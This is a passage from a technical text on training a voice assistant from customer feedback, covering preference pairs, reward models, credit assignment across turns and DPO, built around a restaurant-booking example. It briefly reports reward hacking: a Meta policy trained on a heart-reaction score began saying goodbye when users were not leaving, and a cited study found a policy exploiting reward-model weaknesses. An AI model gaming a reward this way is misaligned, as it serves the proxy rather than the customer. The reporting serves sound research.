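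A more basic difficulty with regeneration is that the revision can use information the assistant could not have had. If nine out of ten customers who say "the Lyric" mean the theatre, searching near the theatre is a good default. If half of them mean the bar, the same pair trains the assistant to guess wrong half the time, and asking a question would be better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues prompted the model to rely only on information available when the person asked, but the model still reads the feedback while revising. For a voice assistant, engineers could apply a stricter rule and limit a revised search to details from the conversation so far and the assistant's own catalogue. If these don't settle which Lyric the customer means, the preferred response has to be a question.

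### Setting fresh responses against the one that failed

Many customers complain without saying how to fix the reply, and "that's wrong" gives a model little to revise with. DRIFT needs only the complaint. It uses the reply that caused the dissatisfaction as the rejected response. The model in training then writes a new reply, which becomes the preferred response even though nobody checks that it is better. After a round of DPO, the updated model writes new preferred responses for the next round, while the rejected ones stay the same.

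Dissatisfaction is also easier to find than satisfaction, appearing in about 12% of the WildFeedback conversations compared with 5%. After two rounds of DRIFT on the full set, the smaller Qwen model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the larger one's from 55.1 to 58.3.

In the main experiment, the model saw the complaint and an instruction to improve when it wrote the new reply. Wang and colleagues then removed both, so the model answered the original request afresh. The smaller model still reached 51.0. The content of the complaints therefore added little, and most of the benefit came from using the failed replies as negative examples. A rival method in which the model wrote both responses itself scored 49.7 under the same conditions.

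The benefit may not depend on real dissatisfaction, though. The rejected replies came from older ChatGPT models, and Qwen2.5 could score well partly by learning to write less like them. Wang and colleagues got similar results (50.3 for the smaller model and 59.3 for the larger) when they ran DRIFT on a different dataset that used GPT-4's scores instead of people's reactions to identify bad replies. Complaints seem to be about as good as an AI judge at finding bad replies, and the conversations already contain them. To measure what the complaints add, engineers could run the same training with randomly chosen replies from the log as the rejected ones.

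Some of the measured gain would also be unwelcome in speech, because a judge may prefer longer written answers that a customer would have to sit through if they were spoken. The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 9.0 points, but by only 3.0 after correcting for length.

DRIFT also works better for essays than for searches. Two long answers to the same question nearly always differ, but a search has so few parts that two attempts can easily be identical. If the current assistant still picks the bar 60% of the time, 60% of its fresh responses will repeat the rejected search, and the assistant will learn nothing from those pairs. Engineers can delete these duplicates automatically. Some of the remaining responses will contain a different mistake, such as searching for a restaurant called the Lyric, and training would reinforce it.

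### Learning from the follow-up without a second response

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the missing response altogether. They run the same model twice over the reply in the log. The first time it sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, the prompt also contains the person's next message, with a note that this is a future message and should guide the answer. For each token (a word or part of a word), they compare the two probabilities:

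$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply, $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $o$ is the follow-up. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a person asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?", the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the person says "I said YES or NO only". The method can then penalise the extra words without penalising the "YES".

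In the Lyric example, suppose the model gives "bar" a probability of 60% when it writes the search, and 5% after seeing "No, the Lyric theatre". Then $A_i$ is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. The party size has a probability of 98% both times, so its $A_i$ is zero. This method therefore locates the mistake within the search, whereas a preference pair labels the whole search as bad.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, though mostly by small amounts. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost about one point on difficult maths and coding prompts. When the researchers trained on random WildChat conversations instead of ones chosen because they contained feedback, Qwen3-8B improved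 less and its maths and coding score fell slightly.

Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate ChatGPT's replies in the log lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the models did not improve by copying those replies.

Irrelevant follow-ups seem to do little harm. After the chatbot drafted an email, the message "What is 27\*4?" barely changed the probabilities. A child's request for a cartoon after a restaurant booking should also have little effect, though the evidence comes from selected examples.

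### Do the corrections help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from replies written with access to the feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or with the original reply and the complaint in its prompt. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of these replies at a time. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 of the longer requests in WildBench.

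| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback raised MT-Bench scores in three of the four comparisons and lowered WildBench scores in all four. Vicuna ended up below its untrained WildBench score of 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that training on replies that had failed may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. The second is that WildBench requests are mostly clear and complete, and a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. The second explanation fits the problem with the Lyric pair, where the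 preferred response depends on something the customer had not yet said.

The models in this experiment were trained only to imitate good replies, without the rejected ones, so the experiment did not test preference pairs. Jin and colleagues found that DPO, which trains on both preferred and rejected replies, worked better than imitation on their own data.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback looks useless because AI judges can't recognise what it contributes. Using 1,000 real text conversations with negative feedback, they had two models revise the criticised replies, once with the feedback and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

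When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the feedback, it more often chose the one written without feedback. In cases where only the revision written with feedback had dealt with the complaint, Gemini chose that revision in 34% of 215 cases for the larger model and 54% of 274 cases for the smaller one.

In the restaurant request, for example, a judge that reads only "a table for four near the Lyric on Friday" has no reason to prefer the theatre to the bar, so it may choose whichever reply has the tidier list. In a separate analysis of replies with planted errors, revisions written with feedback contained more changes of substance and fewer changes of style than revisions written without it.

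The figures for real conversations are not very reliable, however. A human annotator checked 63 of Gemini's verdicts on whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, and the two agreed with a kappa of only 0.24. If each had counted 80% of the revisions as successful, for example, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 76% of cases, compared with 68% by chance.

This weakens the 34% and 54% figures most, because each of those cases depends on two verdicts. If each verdict is right 76% of the time and the mistakes are independent, both are right in fewer than 60% of cases. In many of the others, the judge may have been right to prefer the revision written without feedback. The gap between 89% and 70% is less affected, but it reflects only whether Gemini thought the reply did what the person had asked for, which is narrower than quality. Only one of the two revisions was written with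 access to that request.

The planted errors provide better evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues altered 2,000 good answers, mostly about maths and code, for example by reversing a condition or deleting an essential step. Here the human checks agreed well with Gemini (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that revision 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one. So the blind spot exists, but it is probably less severe than the real conversations suggest. It also seems to be worse for problems the judge could not solve on its own. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, it chose correctly in 87.7% of the cases it could fix unaided and in 72.2% of those it could fix only with feedback.

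The blind spot explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. When their reward model couldn't see the complaint, replies written with feedback won only 19% of comparisons on LMSYS, which could well be because the model lacked the relevant information. But they won only 48% even when it could see the complaint. The fall on WildBench is harder still to explain this way, because the trained models were answering new requests, so there was no hidden correction for the judge to miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they show that corrections contain useful information but not that training on them improves a model.

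For a voice assistant, corrections are likely to be most useful when they supply facts the model could not have guessed, such as which theatre people in a particular town usually mean by "the Lyric". In such cases, engineers can also use a simple program instead of the judge. If the customer accepted a restaurant near the theatre, the program can check whether the regenerated search names the same theatre. A reward-model filter like the one Jin and colleagues used might otherwise discard revisions that were possible only because of the correction.

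The wording of the correction matters too. With the planted errors, feedback that supplied the fix, as "No, the Lyric theatre" does, raised success rates by 9 to 32 points, depending on the model. Feedback that only identified the problem raised them by 6 to 17 points, and a bare "wrong" raised them by 3 to 10, about a third as much as supplying the fix.

### Corrections that apply to only one customer

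Even a clear correction can make a bad training example. If engineers turn "make it six thirty" into a pair that prefers a booking for six thirty over one for seven, the assistant will learn to favor six thirty for other customers too. Learning directly from the follow-up has the same flaw. If the probability of "seven" falls from 50% to 2% once the model has seen the correction, $A_i$ is about −3.2, which discourages "seven" more strongly than "bar". The assistant would then tend to avoid booking for seven even when that is a sensible time.

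Don-Yehiya and colleagues filter out personal feedback by keeping a complaint only if it identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or crucial missing information. Slightly under half of the real feedback passed, so a company that trained on every correction could be using as many personal corrections as general ones.

"Make it six thirty" fails the test, but it may still point to a general problem, because the assistant booked a table without asking for a time. Engineers could build a different pair from the same turn, with "What time would you like?" as the preferred response and the booking for seven as the rejected one. Asking saves a correction for customers who would change the time but adds a turn for everyone else, so it makes more sense if 60% of customers change the time than if 5% do.

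Engineers can also use counts to test corrections that seem general. "No, the Lyric theatre" passes the filter if most people in the town mean the theatre, but an AI model can't determine that from a single conversation. Engineers can count how many of the people who asked for "the Lyric" and got the bar then switched to the theatre.

Personal corrections are still useful if the model knows whom they apply to. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise each person's preferences from past conversations and included the summary in the context of every pair. With a summary such as "usually eats at about six thirty", the pair in which six thirty is the preferred answer would teach the assistant to use what it knows about a customer, rather than a new default for everyone. When the trained model also received a summary when answering, its win rate for personalisation rose from 54.6% to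 62.5%, while its win rate for following instructions fell by one point. An AI judge made these comparisons using preferences it inferred from the same kind of history.

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted a model to one simulated user, who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adjusted. Doing this for real customers would require storing a separate set of changes to the model for each of them. A shared speaker would also have to identify who is talking, or it could apply one person's preferences, such as early dinners, to the whole household.

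## Training a reward model on conversation feedback

Engineers can build a preference pair from a correction such as "No, the Lyric theatre", but most feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a "thanks", labels only one response. They can train a reward model on either pairs or single labels, but the two methods need different loss functions, and the resulting models' scores mean different things.

### Single labels or pairs

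Let $r(x,y)$ be the model's raw output for response $y$ in context $x$. With single labels, the model turns this output into a probability $s=\sigma(r(x,y))$ that the response will get the signal, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The label $\ell$ is 1 if the signal came and 0 if it didn't. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{BCE}}=-\big[\ell\log s+(1-\ell)\log(1-s)\big]$$

If the model predicts a 0.9 probability that the customer will say "thanks", the loss is 0.11 if they say it and 2.30 if they don't.

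With pairs, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$:

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses. If the preferred response scores 3 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.13, the same as for scores of 103 and 101. The scores can therefore rank two responses to the same request, but a higher score for a booking than for a weather report doesn't mean that the booking went better.

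A reward model trained on single labels can predict the label partly from the customer's request, regardless of what the assistant said. For example, customers may thank the assistant more often for making a booking than for setting a timer. Comparing two responses to the same request cancels out this effect.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns without paired comparisons. They took a public set of paired text replies, kept one reply at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A model trained on these single labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on the full pairs. With more than 100,000 examples, the gap was marginal. However, the test conditions favoured single labels, because every reply had a definite label and about half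 were good, whereas real customers leave most responses unlabelled.

Binary cross-entropy suits signals that arrive one response at a time, such as a thumbs-down, an interruption or a cancellation. It also suits forecasting how often a signal will occur. Bradley-Terry suits corrections that engineers have turned into pairs, and reviewers' side-by-side comparisons of two responses. Comparisons may also work better for speech. The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a spoken conversation model, describes a reward that compares each response with a reference response in the same dialogue. The model's developers consider many qualities of spoken interaction hard to calibrate with a single absolute score.

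In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort people's follow-up messages in WildChat into four grades: outright rejection (1), correcting an error (2), an engaged follow-up question (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). They dropped unclear follow-ups and kept about 186,000 labelled replies. Their reward model estimates the probability that a reply's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, with a binary cross-entropy loss for each. The score is one plus the sum of the three probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. This method uses the order of the grades without assuming that they are equally far apart.

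WildReward's scores separated well-received replies from badly received ones across different conversations better than scores from several models trained on pairs. This fits the theory, but the test labels came from the same sorting process as WildReward's training data, which the other models had never seen. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the data rather than the loss.

### Meta's model of Love reactions

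Users of Meta AI, Meta's text chatbot, can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions as a signal partly because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. This link was stronger than the one for thumbs-up. But hearts and continued use may be linked because people who already like a chatbot both give more hearts and come back more.

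The researchers trained the reward model on one million examples. They raised the share with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate only about 1,000 examples would have had one. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the person's latest message, the chatbot's response and a label for whether that response got a heart. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, replaced its text output with a single score and trained it with binary cross-entropy.

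The reward model achieved an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training data. This means that it scored a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. But the two messages usually come from different conversations. People often give hearts to end a conversation warmly, so a model could do well on this test by recognising farewells and still be poor at choosing between two replies to the same question.

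In a more useful test, the researchers compared whole versions of the chatbot. Ten versions answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live reaction rate during A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but a correlation in that range is still strong enough to help a company reject a bad version before release.

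None of the ten versions had been optimised directly for hearts, so the correlation may not hold for a policy that has been. A policy that Meta trained heavily on the score began saying goodbye when users were not ending the conversation.

The model's main weakness was in distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, even though people did give hearts to factual answers they believed were right. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A similar model for a voice assistant might give a high score to a cheerful reply that confirms a table at the wrong restaurant.

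The reward model also sometimes gives low scores to valid refusals, because people rarely give positive feedback when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing some of these examples with a simple safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward model.

Peng and colleagues had more success with complaints about refusals. They corrected the labels of only 572 replies in which the chatbot had rightly refused and the person had objected. This made the reward model better balanced. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on test pairs where the refusal was the better reply, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on pairs where the request was harmless and the helpful answer was better.

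Meta's model also treats every message without a heart as a negative example. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tested this choice on text datasets with known ratings by hiding most of the ratings to simulate missing feedback. On one dataset, a model that treated missing feedback as negative explained 15% of the variation in the true ratings, while the paper's method, ImplicitRM, explained 52%.

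ImplicitRM trains a second model to estimate how likely a person is to react at all. Suppose a response has an 80% chance of pleasing the customer, and pleased customers react to this kind of response 10% of the time. If the customer stays silent, there is a 78% chance they were pleased, so training counts the silence as mostly positive. If pleased customers react 90% of the time, the chance that a silent customer was pleased falls to 29%.

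A log records only how many hearts a response gets, which depends on both how many people like it and how many of those people react. A response that most people like but few react to can therefore get as many hearts as one that few people like but most of those react to. The paper's proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, so engineers would still need to audit them.

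### Turning scores back into real rates

Because Meta raised the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10%, the model's raw scores are much higher than the real probability of a heart. Engineers can undo this if they dropped the negative examples at random. At the natural rate, 100,000 hearts come with about 99.9 million messages without one. Keeping 900,000 of those means keeping a share $k$ of about 0.9%. Each raw score $s$ then corresponds to a real probability of:

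$$p=\frac{ks}{ks+1-s}$$

A raw score of 0.5 means a probability of about 0.9%, and a raw score of 0.9 means about 7.5%. If the engineers had mostly kept negatives from certain kinds of conversation, the formula would not apply.

The correction never changes which of two responses scores higher, but it can change which version of an assistant has the higher average score. Suppose one version scores 0.5 on every response, and another scores 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest. Both average 0.5. After correction, the first should get hearts on 0.9% of its responses and the second on about 3.8%. To forecast the live rate, engineers should therefore correct each score before averaging.

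### Scoring a whole conversation

Suppose a customer asks for a table on Friday and the assistant books one for Thursday. The customer doesn't notice and asks about parking, then about vegetarian dishes, then has the assistant text the details to a friend. The assistant handles all three requests well. A reward model that judges only the last response will give that response a high score, although the friend now has the wrong day.

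Letting the reward model read the whole conversation doesn't necessarily help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that the conversations in a preference pair often differ only in their final turn. If both conversations contain the mistaken Thursday booking, training on the Bradley-Terry comparison gives the model little reason to penalise it.

Li and colleagues generate pairs of text conversations that differ over several turns:

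1. They take the opening turns of a conversation from an existing dataset and make two copies.
2. A language model playing the person writes the next message in each copy.
3. In the first copy, another language model acting as the assistant answers normally.
4. In the second copy, the assistant model invents a closely related but different request and answers that one instead. The invented request doesn't stay in the conversation, so the reply simply looks slightly off.
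5. They repeat this for up to five turns, then label the first copy as preferred.

In the restaurant conversation, the assistant in the second copy might search for a table at a restaurant called the Lyric instead of a table near the theatre. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same, except that it compares two whole conversations.

The researchers added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. To test it, they had a chatbot write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and used the reward model to pick one. An AI judge generally preferred the resulting conversations to those guided by a reward model trained without the extra pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of mainly single-turn comparisons, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

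Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the extra training conversations, simulated the user in the test, and judged the results, so the reward model may partly have learned to favor responses that Gemini rates highly. The comparison model was also trained on fewer pairs, so some of the gain could come from the larger dataset.

The failures MUSIC generates also differ from the Thursday booking, because the assistant keeps giving flawed replies instead of making one early mistake and then answering well. Engineers could generate a closer example by changing the day in one booking and keeping every later reply equally good. A reward model could then score the correct conversation higher only by detecting the wrong day.

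Engineers could also score each response separately and take the average. If the Thursday booking gets 0.1 and the three later responses get 0.9 each, the average is 0.7, which still looks good. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used this kind of average to train a text model in conversations with simulated users. The policy exploited the same weaknesses in the reward model as it did in single-turn training.

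### Sharing out one result among the turns

Often the only feedback is one result for the whole conversation, such as a rating at the end or a cancellation the next day. Engineers then have to estimate how much each response contributed to that result, a problem called credit assignment.

The simplest rule gives every response an equal share of the conversation's score. This is wrong for any one conversation, but it can work over many. Suppose customers cancel 30% of bookings when the assistant never asked for a time, and 10% when it did. If each cancellation subtracts one point and each conversation has four responses, the average penalty per response is 0.075 points when the assistant didn't ask and 0.025 when it did. The difference shows up as long as the two groups are otherwise similar. But the harmless responses around the bad one receive the same penalty, so the model needs a lot of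 data to learn which response mattered.

#### Using local cues to divide a rating

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, tried to learn the shares. They used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which lasted 31 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers trained a text model to give each turn $t$ a score $r_t$, so that the scores add up to the overall rating $R$. Many different splits produce the same total, so they also used the listener's face as a guide:

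$$L=\lambda\Big(R-\sum_t r_t\Big)^2+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big(f_t-r_t\big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, and $f_t$ is 1 if software classified the listener's expression after turn $t$ as positive and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between matching the rating and matching the classified expressions. To save computation, the software estimates the sum from a random sample of turns. Training uses the video, but the finished model reads only text.

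Without the facial data, the model gave nearly every turn a similar score. Adding the data made the scores vary more and barely affected how closely their sum matched the rating. The model's squared error was only 28% lower than that of guessing the average rating every time. A method based on equal shares did worse than always guessing the average.

The researchers then used the scores to train Llama 2, and crowd workers judged its text replies. The workers said they would talk again to the original model in 28% of cases and to the trained one in 42%. The figure was 11% after training on the ratings alone and 26% after training on the faces alone. Combining the two seems to have helped, although the researchers trained each version only once. The figure for the real people's replies was only 17%, so the workers may have been rewarding a chatbot's eager style more than good conversation.

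A voice assistant without a camera would need a different cue. Engineers could set $f_t$ to 0 when the customer rephrases right after a response and to 1 when they move on. Any errors in detecting rephrases would then carry over into the split.

#### Learning the shares from results alone

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, learn a score for each turn without local cues. They train a copy of the language model, $\pi_\phi$, and compare it with a fixed reference model. The score of turn $k$ is the sum, over all its tokens, of how much more likely the trained copy is to write each one:

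$$S_k=\beta\sum_i\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,i}\mid\text{context})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,i}\mid\text{context})}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores. Training adds up the scores of all the turns, passes the total through $\sigma$, and uses binary cross-entropy to fit the output to the conversation's result, a number between 0 and 1. If a certain kind of clarifying question appears mostly in successful conversations, the copy becomes more likely to write it, and the question's score goes up.

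One version of the method then divides the result $R$ in proportion to the exponentials of these scores:

$$R_k=R\,\frac{\exp(S_k/\eta)}{\sum_j\exp(S_j/\eta)}$$

The shares always add up to $R$. A large $\eta$ makes them nearly equal, and a very small one gives almost all of $R$ to the highest-scoring turn.

Wang and colleagues tested this in text conversations with simulated users, covering maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. The table shows results for a small Qwen2.5 model trained with one of the three algorithms they tried. The document score measures overlap with a target text.

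| How the result was shared | Maths accuracy | Document score | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full result to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares, equal on average | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by an AI judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Learned shares | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Learned shares did best on all three tasks, most clearly on documents. Three human experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The learned scores matched 48 of their 64 choices (75%), compared with about 16 expected from random guessing.

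Gemini 3 Pro matched 58 of the 64, so a strong AI judge can assign credit better than the learned scores do. The researchers used the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B as the judge in the table because calling a stronger model throughout training would have been slow and expensive. A company that can afford a stronger judge might get better results than those in the third row.

### The cancelled booking

Suppose the assistant loses one point for the next-day cancellation in the restaurant conversation. The table shows three ways to divide this penalty among the assistant's four responses. The learned split uses invented scores of −0.5, 0.2, −1.2 and 0.5, with $\eta=1$.

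| Response | All on the last response | Equal shares | Illustrative learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches near the wrong place | 0 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Reads out a long list | 0 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| Books a table for seven o'clock | 0 | −0.25 | −0.52 |
| Changes the time to six thirty | −1 | −0.25 | −0.09 |

The formula from Wang and colleagues gives the best turn the largest share of a reward, so the scores need a change of sign when the reward is negative. If engineers only set $R$ to −1, the formula would assign 44% of the blame to the time change because it has the highest score. The table instead uses $-S_k$ in the exponentials, so that the worst turn loses the most. Alternatively, engineers can give a cancelled booking a result of 0 and a kept one a result of 1, and compare the two kinds of conversation during training.

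The learned split gives the largest share of the penalty to the booking, which is plausible if bookings often end in cancellation when the assistant hasn't asked for a time. It still gives a quarter of the penalty to the first search, even though the customer corrected that mistake before the assistant booked anything. A better model would give the search little or no penalty, because the mistake no longer mattered after the correction.

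All three splits are wrong if the customer cancelled because a guest fell ill. Over many conversations, illness should affect good and bad responses about equally, so it mostly adds noise. Cancellations are a bigger problem when their rate depends on the kind of customer. If people who book for large groups cancel more often, the assistant's usual responses to large groups will look worse than they are. Engineers can reduce this bias by comparing each booking with others of the same size.

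### Checks before using the model

Engineers should test the reward model against audited conversations as well as customers' signals, because a model can predict hearts well and still score quality poorly. For pairs of responses, accuracy is the share in which the model gives the higher score to the response reviewers preferred. If the model is right on 80% of 400 audited pairs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The test conversations should come from a later period than the training data, and ideally from different customers.

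A reward model can have high overall accuracy and still have a serious weakness. Before Peng and colleagues corrected the refusals, their smaller model was right on 80.0% of ordinary chat pairs despite its bias against refusing. A voice assistant would need separate accuracy figures for bookings, factual questions and refusals, and a set of conversations that each contain one early mistake, like the Thursday booking.

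A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it predicts a 2% chance of a "thanks" for each of 10,000 responses, about 200 customers should say it. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates across groups of predictions. Peng and colleagues used the score gap between two replies to estimate how likely their model was to be right, then adjusted the estimates on half of the test data. The resulting error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model.

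For a rare signal, a low calibration error isn't enough to show that a model is useful. A model that predicts a 0.1% chance of a heart for every message would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless, so engineers should also check how well it separates good responses from bad ones. Engineers can also use a well-calibrated model to decide which comparisons to trust. Peng and colleagues reached 87% accuracy by keeping only the comparisons with the largest score gaps, roughly half of the total. A company could send the comparisons with smaller gaps to reviewers.

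Engineers should run a separate test for length, because a policy can easily learn to talk more if longer responses score higher. The correlation between length and score in Meta's model was only 0.10. For a voice assistant, engineers should measure length in seconds of speech and check each kind of request on its own, because the overall correlation could be near zero if longer responses score higher for recipes and lower for timers. They can also add ten seconds of filler to good responses and check that the scores don't rise.

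Finally, engineers should repeat the accuracy and calibration tests for each group of customers. Variety in the training data seems to help. With the same amount of data, Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the examples came from ten times as many people. A voice company could therefore limit how many examples it takes from each household.

More data won't recover complaints that the speech recogniser misheard. The reward model will still appear well calibrated for the affected customers when tested against logged complaints, because the log is missing the same complaints as the training data. To find the problem, reviewers have to listen to a sample of those customers' conversations and judge the assistant's responses themselves.

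## Optimising the assistant over several turns

A reward model can score responses, but the assistant improves only when engineers change its policy. Most methods for doing this share one objective, which is to earn as much reward as possible without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a response from the new policy $\pi$, and $r$ is its reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

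In the Lyric example, suppose the reference policy asks which Lyric the customer means 20% of the time and searches straight away the other 80%. Asking earns one point and searching earns nothing. With $\beta=1$, a policy that always asked would earn the full point but incur a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The reference policy has a total of 0.20, and the best policy, which asks about 40% of the time, has a total of 0.30. With $\beta=0.25$, the best policy would ask 93% of the time.

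These figures come from a formula for the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of response the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. In a conversation, $r$ can be the reward for the whole exchange, and the total penalty is the sum of the penalties at each of the assistant's turns.

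### Three ways to raise the reward

The simplest method is expert iteration, which trains the assistant to imitate the highest-scoring of several responses it wrote to the same request. If the assistant asks the question 20% of the time, four samples will include at least one question 59% of the time. One round of training should therefore raise the share of questions to about 59%. The method has no explicit penalty, but each round can only favour responses that the assistant already gives. Taking more samples also makes the winner more likely to be a response that the reward model overrates.

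Reinforcement learning also uses the bad responses. It makes a response more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. PPO estimates the expected score with a second network, which needs a lot of memory when both networks are language models. A newer algorithm, GRPO, instead samples a group of responses to the same request and compares each one's score with the group's average. If four responses scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average would be 0.5, so GRPO would encourage the first response, discourage the last and leave the other two alone.

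DPO trains on existing pairs, without fresh samples. To derive it, Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to the request. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models becomes a loss for the policy itself:

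$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred response $y^+$ and away from the rejected response $y^-$. Suppose the reference policy asks the question with probability 20% and searches near the wrong Lyric with probability 60%. Before training, both probability ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of the question to 40% and lowers that of the search to 30%, then with $\beta=1$ the margin is log 2 − log ½ = 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22.

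Engineers often use a much smaller $\beta$, such as 0.1, and the same change then gives a margin of 0.14. For the margin to reach 1.39, the odds of the question against the search would have to rise about a millionfold.

Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the most influence. Each pair's influence is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This factor is 0.5 before training and 0.2 once the margin reaches 1.39. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

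The loss depends only on the two ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. If the question dropped from 20% to 10% and the search from 60% to 7.5%, the margin would again be 1.39. The assistant would give some other response 82.5% of the time, and the pair gives no evidence of whether those responses are good.

In tests with text models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based training on summaries and single replies. It also beat PPO on Alexa's rewrites of contextual requests. None of these tests involved planning over several turns.

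### Pairs that are the wrong way round

Preference pairs from customers' corrections contain mistakes, but the plain DPO loss treats every pair as correct. The loss always falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, from 0.22 at a margin of 1.39 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so training keeps widening the margin on every pair, including the mistaken ones.

If an audit finds that a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is reversed, engineers can build that share into the loss:

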